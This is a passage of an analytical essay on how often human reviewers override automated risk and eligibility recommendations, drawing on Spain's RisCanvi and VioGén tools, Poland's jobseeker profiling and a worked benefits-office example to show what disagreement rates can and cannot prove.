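# Monitoring human deference to automated decision recommendations

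## When reviewers almost never disagree with the tool

Many public authorities and companies use software to propose a decision about a person and leave the final decision to an employee. For example, the software scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, or sorts benefit claims into those to pay and those to refuse. The *recommendation* is the score, category or proposed decision that the software gives the employee. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the recommendation and makes or confirms the final decision. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, and the *disagreement rate* is the share of all cases that end in an override.

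In some deployed systems, reviewers very rarely disagree with the tool. Two Spanish tools, RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons and VioGén in police stations across most of the country, both have a reported disagreement rate of about 5%. Employment officers in Poland changed the category a profiling system gave to jobseekers even less often. Critics think such low rates show that the human check exists only on paper, while the officials who run the tools don't find them alarming. How to interpret the 5% depends largely on exactly what it counts, and working that out requires knowing how the reviewers do their work.

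### RisCanvi

The Catalan prison service introduced the RisCanvi ("risk change") tool in 2009. The tool estimates five risks for each prisoner: self-harm, violence inside the prison, breach of the sentence (such as not returning from leave), reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. A short version has 10 items. The full version has 43, and staff use it when the short one gives a high risk, when the offence was violent, or when they think the case needs it. They repeat the assessment about every six months.

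*El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023) describes how RisCanvi is used in practice, based on 20 interviews with prison staff, officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. A jurist, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker each record evidence on the items in their own field, such as earlier violence, drug use or family support. A validator, usually a middle manager, then marks each item as present, possible or absent, and the software converts the marks into a low, medium or high risk level. Under the manual, the team should mark the items together. All but one of the team members interviewed said that the validator does this alone, mostly for lack of time, and one of the two validators interviewed said that validators rarely have direct contact with prisoners.

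Staff may raise or lower a level that looks wrong to them. The manual lists no grounds for doing this. One of the two validators regularly changes levels in both directions, while the other very rarely changes them, and only to raise them.

The 95% figure comes from Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department. He told the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that "in 95% of cases, if not more" the algorithm's result matches the one the validators decide on (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). The figure measures agreement on the risk level, not on leave, transfer or parole, which are decided later and involve other people, including judges. Staff told Alemán Aróstegui that they recommend leave for prisoners with a high score if there is a plan for managing the risk.

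The uncorrected score still matters in court. Reports to the judge often state the level without any explanation. One appeal judge reasoned that, since staff can correct a level, a high one left unchanged must deserve some weight even where the report favours leave. Yet several staff members said they leave levels they disagree with unchanged because they attach little importance to them, so a judge may mistake their indifference for endorsement.

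The only figure with a stated source is an official's estimate in an interview. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a 2024 audit by an organisation that examines algorithms from the outside, seems more exact, putting changes at "less than 5% of cases", but Eticas' summary of the audit gives no source for the number. Desmarais, in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, also quotes the head of Eticas as saying that there is no measurement of how people handle the tool's suggestions.

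That estimate also misses some disagreement. One validator said that when she disagrees with a level, she first goes back to the evidence and the item marks to see whether a change there would move the result, and alters the level directly only if that fails. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice reported in focus groups, where professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a high mark on one item with a low mark on another until the score matches their own view of the person. A log would show agreement in these cases, even though staff had adjusted the score to fit their judgement.

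As for accuracy, the best-known figures come from an official report of 2014, which counted a medium or high level as a warning and gave a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. Sensitivity is the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool had flagged: of every 100 people who reoffended, 77 had a medium or high level. AlgorithmWatch describes it as the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend, which is a different quantity and was far smaller. By the article's own account 82% of the warnings proved wrong, so about 18% proved right. (The article calls the 82% a false-positive rate. That term means the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged, here 43%.)

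The percentages are consistent because few people reoffended. They imply that roughly 110 of every 1,000 released prisoners reoffend. The tool flags 85 of those 110, but also 383 of the 890 who don't reoffend. So of the 468 people it flags, 85, or 18%, reoffend.

Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, used more recent data. It reports the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The full version's AUC ranged from 0.64 for breach of sentence to 0.80 for self-harm, with 0.68 for violent reoffending, about the level of comparable tools abroad. The full version rated only 28% of the prisoners who later reoffended violently as high risk, and 10% of those who did not. The 28% is so far below 77% partly because medium ratings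 no longer count as warnings here. Dribia found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version. It recommended a new model or, failing that, new cut-off points.

Eticas concluded from interviews and public data that the tool was neither reliable nor fair. But the justice department told the newspaper Ara that Dribia's audit had confirmed a "robust predictive capacity" and that a recalibration was under way. Dribia examined the algorithm's output but not the people who validate it, so its audit cannot show whether validators catch the bad scores.

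### VioGén

VioGén dates from 2007 and belongs to Spain's interior ministry. Police use it throughout the country except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer goes through a form with her and marks each of its 35 to 39 items (the number depends on the version) as present or absent. The officer can also use witnesses, material evidence and police databases. A formula then assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme.

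In VioGén, the officer who enters the data also decides whether to keep the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), officers who see a greater danger can raise the score by hand. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* also describes a power to increase the score but none to reduce it. If officers can only raise scores, those who think a score is too high cannot override it, and their disagreement never appears in the override rate.

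The level determines the protection. Women at the lowest levels get little more than follow-up calls. Those at higher levels get patrols near their home, access to a shelter and monitoring of the aggressor, and those at the extreme level get round-the-clock police surveillance. Prosecutors and judges also see the score. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. The New York Times described the case in a 2024 investigation, carried by The Star, in which officials said police accept the scores about 95% of the time.

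AlgorithmWatch attributes that number to a 2014 study, and it has appeared repeatedly since. Officials may have had a newer count in 2024, but the published accounts contain no sign of one. If they did not, the figure describes officers using a form that the ministry has since revised, including in 2019, when it added a separate scale for homicide risk.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed and comes largely from the ministry. A 2017 study by the team in charge of VioGén found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. Ministry figures show that about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk later reported new harm. The New York Times examined judicial reviews of 98 homicides and found that 55 of the women had received a negligible or low score.

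The 55 deaths are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. About 83% of the active cases in 2024 had a score indicating little risk, so women with such scores made up a smaller share of the dead than of all cases. This comparison is rough because the homicides come from earlier years. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. High scores are also hard to judge, because if patrols prevent an attack on a woman with a high score, the score will look like a false alarm. Martínez Garay (2025) allows for this in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* and still concludes that VioGén identifies low risk well and high risk much less well. The same report reaches a similar conclusion about RisCanvi's scores for violent reoffending.

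In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that officers must enter more information. Agencies can share data more easily, and some women will receive a personal protection plan. These changes may improve the scores, but they do little to show whether officers question them.

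### Two readings of the same rate

Eticas concludes that if officers keep the score in 95% of cases and the score fixes the protection, the system decides who gets protected. The audit of RisCanvi lists its own low figure for disagreement under "missing human intervention". The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal discusses both tools under the heading of automation bias and argues that algorithmic efficiency weakens officials' capacity to decide. The dispute also matters legally, because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

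These critics allege *deference*, which means adopting a recommendation because the tool made it rather than on the basis of one's own assessment of the case. One possible cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the available evidence, even when the advice is wrong. Deference describes how a particular decision was made, and automation bias may or may not have contributed to it.

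Some of the best support for the critics comes from inside the Catalan administration. An official in the prisoner classification service told Alemán Aróstegui that teams correct the risk level less often than they should. A prison psychologist said that she and her colleagues cannot really challenge a score they disagree with, because they do not know how the algorithm weighs the items.

The officials argue more from the tools' results than from the rate itself. Camps says that RisCanvi guides decisions without dictating them. The interior ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%, though a fall over so many years could have other causes. If the tools are that good, we would expect reviewers to agree with them often, especially when the reviewers' own observations go into the score. The validator who rarely corrects a level said this was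 because she normally agrees with it.

An experiment by Portela and colleagues gives this view some support. They asked people to predict violent reoffending in 11 cases, then showed them the predictions of a model built on RisCanvi's items and let them revise their own. Experts in the field, many of them from the justice department, revised 37% of their predictions. Across all participants with relevant training, including data scientists, moving towards the tool raised average accuracy, measured by AUC, from 0.64 to 0.71. However, the groups were small and the predictions did not affect any prisoner's freedom.

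The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the tool's recommendations when they are right and departing from them when they are wrong. Following the tool is therefore not a fault in itself. The *catch rate*, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, is a useful measure of whether they depart from it when they should. The disagreement rate is the share of all cases in which reviewers override the tool, whether or not they are right to.

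For that reason, a higher override rate doesn't guarantee better review either. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) looked at 40,539 people whom staff in Ontario had assessed with a tool from the family that RisCanvi's designers drew on. Staff overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk. Rates near 5% are evidently not inevitable with such tools. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether the Ontario staff were judging better than their Catalan colleagues or only more cautiously.

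### A benefits office

It is hard to define a wrong recommendation when the tool gives risk scores. If a prisoner with a high score never reoffends, that doesn't show the score was wrong, just as a dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 60% chance of rain was wrong. An invented case with a checkable answer is easier to reason about.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. A reviewer sees this recommendation together with the claim file, then confirms or changes the recommendation. Reviewers change 800 of the 40,000 recommendations they see each year, a disagreement rate of 2%.

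A manager who knows only this can't tell whether the reviewers are catching the software's errors. The software may err in exactly 800 cases and the reviewers find every one, a catch rate of 100%. But it could also err in thousands of cases while the reviewers confirm its recommendations with little checking, and the 800 changes have little to do with the errors. The log would show 39,200 confirmations either way.

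An audit then checks a sample of claims against the benefit rules and finds that the software was wrong on 10% of them. At that rate, it makes about 4,000 wrong recommendations a year, so reviewers' low rate of disagreement can't be explained by the software being almost always right. The audit doesn't show how many of the reviewers' 800 changes were to those 4,000 claims, or why they confirmed the other wrong recommendations.

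## What the disagreement rate can prove by itself

Reviewers at the benefits office override 2% of the software's recommendations, and the software is wrong in 10% of cases. Even if every override corrects a mistake, reviewers catch only 2 of the 10 mistakes in every 100 cases, so they miss at least four out of five. This holds whatever the reviewers were thinking and however carefully they read the files.

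### The most that reviewers can catch

The office can only grant or refuse, so every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision.

Let D be the disagreement rate, E the tool's error rate, C the errors caught and I the errors introduced, all as shares of the total number of cases. Then:

D = C + I

Error rate after review = E − C + I

Review changes accuracy by C − I, where C is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error and I is the share in which the reviewer introduces one. Neither can be larger than the disagreement rate, D, so review can raise or lower accuracy by at most D. If the system's error rate is E, reviewers catch C/E of its errors, which can't be more than D/E.

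For the benefits office, D/E is 2% divided by 10%, or 20%. Reviewers made 800 overrides, so they caught at most 800 of the 4,000 errors, and at least 3,200 wrong recommendations became wrong decisions. This is true whether the reviewers deferred to the software or studied every file and sincerely agreed with its recommendations.

Where the office falls within these limits depends on how many of the 800 overrides were right.

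| Overrides that were right | Catch rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20% | 8% |
| 600 | 15% | 9% |
| 400 | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 2% | 11.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 12% |

For example, if 600 overrides are right, reviewers remove 600 errors and add 200, which leaves 3,600 wrong decisions, or 9%. If 400 are right, the review has no net effect on accuracy. We would expect the row with 80 if reviewers picked claims to override at random, because only one recommendation in ten is wrong.

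Similar net changes can hide different numbers of new errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies the same accounting to AI systems that override a majority vote among AI answers to competition mathematics questions. In one test, eight computer programs could override the vote if at least five of them agreed on another answer. Per 100 questions, this fixed 2.81 errors and introduced 0.67, a net gain of 2.15 points. When at least six programs had to agree, the overrides fixed 2.59 errors and introduced none, a net gain of 2.59 points. New errors matter more in a benefits office than in a mathematics contest, because the office's bad overrides harm different people from those its good overrides help.

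Without the audit, the disagreement rate would prove very little. If the software were wrong in only 2% of cases, the same 800 overrides could correct every error, or they could all replace correct recommendations and leave 1,600 wrong decisions.

The audit has a margin of error too. If the inspectors checked 400 claims and found 40 wrong recommendations, the software's true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 13%. The cap on the catch rate would then be between about 15% and 29%, so even at the high end, reviewers would miss about seven errors in ten.

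### How often independent judges disagree

Without an audit, one can still estimate, under assumed error rates, how often a reviewer who formed a separate view would disagree with the tool. Suppose the tool and the reviewer each decide without seeing the other's answer, each is wrong in 15% of cases, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of cases.

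By the general formula in *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), two independent judges with accuracies p and q are both right or both wrong in a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. This share rises quickly as the judges improve. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree 90.5% of the time. Some of the agreement between a good tool and a good reviewer therefore comes from their accuracy alone.

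Human raters can differ a good deal even when they use the same tool. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for American prison agencies, describes a study of a risk tool used for people appearing before the Pennsylvania Parole Board. Two raters assigned the same risk level (high, medium or low) in only 71% of cases. The tool belongs to the same family as the one that staff overrode in Ontario.

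Against this background, a disagreement rate of 3% between two judges who are each wrong 15% of the time looks remarkably low. They can only reach it if they mostly make their mistakes on the same cases. The error correlation measures this: it is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate judges always err together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases in which both judges are wrong, where e and f are their error rates and ρ is the error correlation:

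Both wrong = ef + ρ√(e(1 − e)f(1 − f))

The disagreement rate is e + f minus twice the share of cases in which both judges are wrong. With both error rates at 15%, it simplifies to 25.5% × (1 − ρ), so a disagreement rate of 3% requires a correlation of about 0.88. Both judges would then be wrong in 13.5% of cases, which means the reviewer, deciding alone, would have to make the same mistake in nine out of ten cases the tool gets wrong.

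As an example of strongly correlated errors, Guo and colleagues describe two radiologists who trained at the same institution, use the same rules of thumb, and are each right 75% of the time. With an illustrative correlation of 0.80, the two would still disagree in 7.5% of cases.

### What shared evidence can explain

Two judges can reach a correlation of 0.88 without either seeing the other's answer, so the figure does not prove copying. If an employer has reported the wrong salary for a claimant, the software and the reviewer will both calculate the wrong entitlement from it. They may also both miss the same clue, or both be prone to error on the same unusual claim.

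*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating the evidence on a question as a set of cues, or separate hints about the answer. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the correlation between their overall readings of the evidence equals the overlap.

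In the model, two judges who are each right 85% of the time and share no cues disagree in 25.5% of cases, as before. They disagree in about 18% of cases if they share half their cues, and in about 8% if they share nine-tenths. The rate falls to 3% only when they share roughly 99%. Shared evidence can therefore explain a large part of the agreement, but in this model it explains all of it only when the two judges know practically the same things.

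Real case files probably produce more agreement than this, because the model assumes that the cues are independent once the right answer is fixed. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, found that the correlation between cues is central to the correlation between judges. A payslip and a bank statement, for instance, are separate documents that reflect the same wage, so software that reads one and a reviewer who reads the other will tend to reach the same decision.

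Experiments differ widely on how often people and software make the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on the same pictures. For line drawings, and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, their errors overlapped about as much as chance would produce. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports much more overlap. When an AI and a first person disagreed, a second person, judging independently, broke the tie. In the disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, and otherwise made the same mistake without deferring to it. Looking at the same material evidently doesn't determine how similar the errors will be, so an office can't rely on a correlation measured on another task.

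The disagreement rate can prove the tool's influence in one case, when we also know the error rate of the reviewers' *unaided judgement*, meaning the decisions they reach without seeing the recommendation. Suppose a separate test shows that the benefits reviewers are wrong in 4% of claims when they work unaided. The software is wrong in 10%, so their unaided decisions must differ from its recommendations in at least 6% of claims. But their actual decisions differ in 2%. Seeing the recommendation must therefore have changed the decision in at least 4% of claims, or 1,600 a year. It must also have made the decisions worse overall, since at least 8% are wrong after review, compared with 4% when reviewers work unaided.

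Without such a test, an individual agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice or already held the same view. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes cases from its measures of reliance if the person's first answer already matched the AI's advice. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise excludes studies that measured only agreement with the AI or switching towards it. A benefits log is even less informative because it doesn't record a first answer.

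### Risk scores and extra categories

So far, a "wrong" recommendation has meant one that broke a rule an inspector could check. For risk scores, people usually define "wrong" by the outcome instead, which makes the cap on the catch rate easy to misread.

Suppose 1,000 prisoners look alike on all the available evidence, and each has a 10% chance of reoffending. A tool rates them all low risk and about 100 reoffend, so measured by outcomes, the tool was wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who confirmed every rating has a catch rate of zero, even though no one could have identified those 100 people from the files. Any catch rate calculated for RisCanvi from later offences has the same problem.

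In *Noise and SJT*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) connect this limit to what the book *Noise* calls "objective ignorance". They estimate it as 1 − R², where R is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted combination of the evidence. If R is 0.6, 64% of the variation in outcomes remains unexplained even with the best weighting. The limit is especially severe for rare events. Hardyman and Austin consider it difficult, if not impossible, to predict which prisoners will take part in killings, escapes or riots.

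An outcome-based error rate therefore counts both mistakes a reviewer could have corrected and bad luck no one could have foreseen. The cap D/E is still arithmetically correct, but a low cap reflects badly on the reviewers only if better use of the evidence would have changed the decision.

Extra categories allow an override to replace one wrong answer with another. If the benefits office could also grant part of a claim, a reviewer might change a wrong refusal to a wrong partial award, which would leave the number of errors unchanged. Suppose that 600 of the 800 overrides correct an error, 100 replace one wrong answer with another, and 100 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The error rate then falls to 8.75%. The caps still hold, because no override can fix more than one error, but fewer of the overrides may correct one.

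With several categories, the benchmark for independent judges changes as well, because two judges who are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. If each judge is wrong 15% of the time, exactly one is wrong in 25.5% of cases and both are wrong in 2.25%, so their expected disagreement is between 25.5% and 27.75%.

### When nearly every recommendation is the same

Suppose a tool rates 95% of people as low risk. A reviewer who writes "low" on every case, without looking at the file or the recommendation, disagrees with the tool in only 5% of cases, even though this reviewer has overridden every high rating the tool gave.

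Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for agreement of this sort. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their overall mix of ratings but assigned them at random. For the reviewer who always writes "low", chance agreement is 95%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa is a clear improvement on the raw rate.

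But lopsided ratings also distort kappa. If a tool and a reviewer each rate 5% of people as high risk and disagree in 3% of cases, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.68. If they each rated half of the people as high risk and still disagreed in 3% of cases, kappa would be 0.94. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this distortion tends to appear once one result makes up more than 60% of cases, and recommends AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to it.

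Reporting agreement separately for each category is often more informative. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* does this for examiners who made a yes/no judgement, and finds 94% agreement on "yes" but 22% on "no". Agreement on a category is twice the number of cases that both raters put in it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For the tool and reviewer who disagree in 3% of cases and each rate 5% as high risk, this gives 98% agreement on low ratings and 70% on high ones, so the high ratings are the ones worth looking into.

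None of these statistics can distinguish deference from independent agreement. A reviewer who copies every recommendation gets a kappa of 1 if the tool uses both categories. Geirhos and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying kappa to whether each judge was right or wrong, which shows whether they fail on the same cases. For the two judges who are each wrong 15% of the time and disagree in 3% of cases, this kappa is 0.88, the same as the error correlation. But this version requires the correct answers, and it would also require the reviewers' unaided judgements.

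Training a tool on unbalanced data may also affect how people use it. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 participants to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of an AI. In one condition, they had trained the AI on data with too many dengue cases, and participants were worse at matching their reliance to whether the advice was correct. The study was small and used lay people, so it is only weak evidence of what trained reviewers would do.

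### Small numbers of overrides

The disagreement rate is precise across the whole office. With 800 overrides in 40,000 cases, the margin of error is about ±0.14 percentage points. The rate is no longer precise when calculated for one reviewer or one month.

When a reviewer has made no overrides in 300 cases, the manager can't conclude that this person never overrides. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n after zero events in n cases. For 300 cases, that limit is 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, to stop researchers from calling a drug safe because nobody in a small trial was harmed.

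A true rate of 1% is still lower than the office's average, so 300 cases without an override are enough to distinguish this reviewer from the average. Fifty cases would not be enough, because a reviewer with a true rate of 2% has a 36% chance of making no overrides in 50 cases.

Comparisons between reviewers need similar caution. A reviewer with a true override rate of 2% will override 8 of 400 cases on average, but anything from 3 to 13 would be unremarkable. Two reviewers with recorded rates of 0.75% and 3.25% might therefore be equally willing to override. This assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers receive a similar mix of cases, which a manager should check before comparing them.

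The accuracy of the overrides is even harder to estimate. A random audit of 500 claims would include only about ten overrides. If seven or eight of them were right, that would be weak evidence that 600 of the 800 overrides in the example were right. The office would do better to draw an extra sample from the overrides alone.

### Why no single override range is healthy

Despite this, practical guides often give a fixed range for the override rate. The healthcare software vendor Censinet lists override rates under 5% in complex tasks as a sign of automation bias. *User override rate*, a guide to measuring AI products, advises investigating rates below 10% and describes 20–40% as "healthy calibration". For prison classification, Hardyman and Austin give a general standard of 5–15%, with about half of the overrides raising the custody level and half lowering it. The Texas Commission on Jail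 Standards' *Monthly Classification Audit Log* (2019) accepts any rate below 15%, so a jail where staff never override would pass.

These ranges contradict each other. The prison standard would accept a rate of 7% and treat 25% as excessive, while the product guide would find 7% suspicious and 25% healthy. They conflict partly because the product guide also counts edits to AI-written text, where a small change can improve a draft that was mostly fine. But people may well apply these ranges to yes/no decisions, where the arithmetic shows they can fail badly.

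If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers who correct every error and change nothing else will have a disagreement rate of 1%, so they will fall below the 5% floor and be classed as biased. To reach 5%, they would have to override correct recommendations in another 4% of cases. The final error rate would then be 4%, four times what the tool achieves alone. But if a tool is wrong in 30% of cases, reviewers with a disagreement rate of 6% clear the floor while missing at least four-fifths of the errors.

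The 20–40% range does worse in the benefits office. Reviewers who override 20% of recommendations when only 10% are wrong must override at least as many right ones as wrong ones. In the best case, they fix all 4,000 errors and introduce 4,000 new ones. At 40%, the final error rate is at least 30%. More generally, in yes/no decisions, review can't improve accuracy once the disagreement rate reaches twice the tool's error rate.

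The prison standard has a more thoughtful rationale. Hardyman and Austin worry that too many overrides make decisions inconsistent, and that staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither justifies 5% or 15% in particular. Expecting an even split between raising and lowering also makes sense only if the form errs equally in both directions. The same guide says that systems designed around male prisoners tend to put women in custody levels that are too high. If so, most correct overrides for women would lower the level.

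Practice can be very far from the standard. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* covers one group of 688 prisoners, of whom 447 scored at the lowest custody level. Staff placed only 30 prisoners at that level, so at least 417 people, or 61% of the group, were placed at a different level from the one they scored. Prison policy may have required some of these changes, which would make them poor evidence about staff judgement. A rate this high needs an explanation, which could involve the form, the policy or the staff.

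A low disagreement rate can also go with good results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from AI systems, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI responses. Under the product guide, a rate that low would call for an investigation. Yet the teams got 81.7% of the questions right, while the best AI on the team got about three-quarters right and the people alone got little more than a third. Part of the gain presumably came from choosing well between two AI answers, which a reviewer with a single recommendation can't do.

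An office that wants a minimum disagreement rate can derive one from the software's error rate. If the benefits office's software is wrong in 10% of cases and the office expects reviewers to catch at least half of those errors, they must disagree with the software in at least 5% of cases. If the software were wrong in 2% of cases, the minimum would be 1%. The office would therefore have to update the threshold whenever the software changed. Reaching the threshold would still not show that the overrides were right, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

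Such a threshold works better as a prompt to review files than as a target for staff. A reviewer under pressure to reach 5% can do so by overriding claims at random, and in the benefits office nine out of ten of those overrides would be mistakes.

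## Explanations that do not depend on automation bias

Reviewers can have a very low disagreement rate without deferring to the tool. They can also defer for reasons other than automation bias. For example, a reviewer may see that a recommendation is wrong and confirm it anyway, because changing it takes too long or annoys a supervisor. The right remedy depends on the cause. Training staff to be more sceptical won't help much if they are already sceptical but have only four minutes to review each file.

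### Agreement without deference

If a tool is right in 99% of cases, careful reviewers will agree with nearly all of its recommendations. Auditors found that the benefits office's software is wrong in 10% of cases, which rules out this explanation there, but only if they sampled the same kind of claims that the reviewers see.

Suppose the office actually received 50,000 claims a year, sent the 10,000 most complicated ones straight to specialists, and gave the other 40,000 to its reviewers. The software might be wrong in 42% of the complicated claims and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. If the auditors sampled from all 50,000, they would report a 10% error rate, and a manager would calculate that the reviewers miss at least four errors in five. Yet the software would have made only 800 errors in the claims the reviewers saw, and their 800 overrides could have corrected all of them.

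Disagreement can also disappear before the tool produces a recommendation. Reviewers who fill in the form that the tool scores can choose answers to get the score they want, as some of the Catalan prison staff did. The resulting agreement doesn't show that their judgement was good, because a reviewer who knows how the answers are scored can make the score match a mistaken view as easily as a sound one, without having to explain that view to anybody.

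The measured catch rate also depends on what the office counts as an override. Suppose reviewers at the benefits office notice gaps in 1,200 files and ask the claimants for more documents. In each case, the software reads the new documents and corrects its wrong recommendation, and the reviewers confirm it. If the log compares only the last recommendation with the final decision, it records 1,200 agreements. Adding these corrections to the 800 overrides, reviewers could have caught 2,000 of the software's 4,000 original errors, or 50% rather than 20%.

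### Jobseekers in Poland

In Poland, clerks deferred to a profiling tool that many of them did not trust. The labour ministry introduced it in 2014 for job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, to match help to people's needs and get better value from a small budget. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the tool used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration, such as age, disability and length of unemployment. A clerk collected the rest in an interview and had to fit the answers to fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers.

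A formula then assigned the person to one of three profiles. The first was for well-qualified people who needed little help. About two-thirds of jobseekers went into the second, which gave access to most of the available support. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres had little to offer this group, so a clerk who confirmed a mistaken assignment to the third profile could cut someone off from training or a subsidised job. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that jobseekers could not appeal against the result.

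Clerks could change the profile, but early statistics show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that clerks accepted 99.4% of profiles, which means they changed 0.6%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, put corrections below 4%, which is consistent with the lower figures.

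AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to justify a profile only if it differed from the computer's, and the system recorded each time they overruled it, which gave them further reason to accept. According to Delobelle and colleagues, clerks accepted even profiles they knew to be wrong. Automation bias can't explain this deference, because the clerks had already noticed the error.

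Job centres also differed in ways the national rate doesn't show. In many, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Some clerks adjusted what they entered to get a particular profile, sometimes to meet the jobseeker's expectations. They influenced the outcome more than an override rate of 1% suggests, though nobody seems to have measured how much more.

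The clerks' record is hard to compare with the tool's accuracy, because the ministry did not design the profiles to predict who would find work. It tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. An override could therefore be right about a person's needs and still conflict with the purpose of the system, which was partly to ration support.

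In the Polish government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and warned of discrimination. After the Human Rights Commissioner brought a case, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The court objected to how the government had made the rules, so its ruling doesn't settle whether the clerks' review was adequate.

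*How context matters* (2025) uses the Polish case to argue that research on human oversight has concentrated too much on cognitive limitations. It also looks at policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. These explanations can overlap. A clerk may be short of time and also afraid of the supervisor, and easing one pressure would not necessarily ease the other.

### Who takes the blame

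The clerks' fear makes sense if a wrong override would have worse consequences for them than a wrong confirmation. They can blame the computer if they wrongly confirm its recommendation, but if they wrongly override it, they have to explain why they thought they knew better.

Suppose a reviewer expects 10 units of blame for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong confirmation, and thinks a recommendation has a 70% chance of being wrong. Overriding it carries expected blame of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, while confirming it carries 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will confirm the recommendation even though it is probably wrong. With these numbers, they will override only when they are more than 83% sure the tool is wrong.

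People cannot always avoid blame by pointing to the computer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

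Fear of blame lowers the disagreement rate only when reviewers expect more blame for a mistaken override than for confirming a wrong recommendation. If they expect equal blame for both, they have no reason to confirm recommendations they think are wrong. Fear of blame may even raise the rate where reviewers expect more blame for confirming. The staff in Ontario, who used overrides mostly to raise risk levels, may have worried more about releasing someone who went on to commit a crime than about holding someone unnecessarily.

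### IPIC and the effort of rejecting

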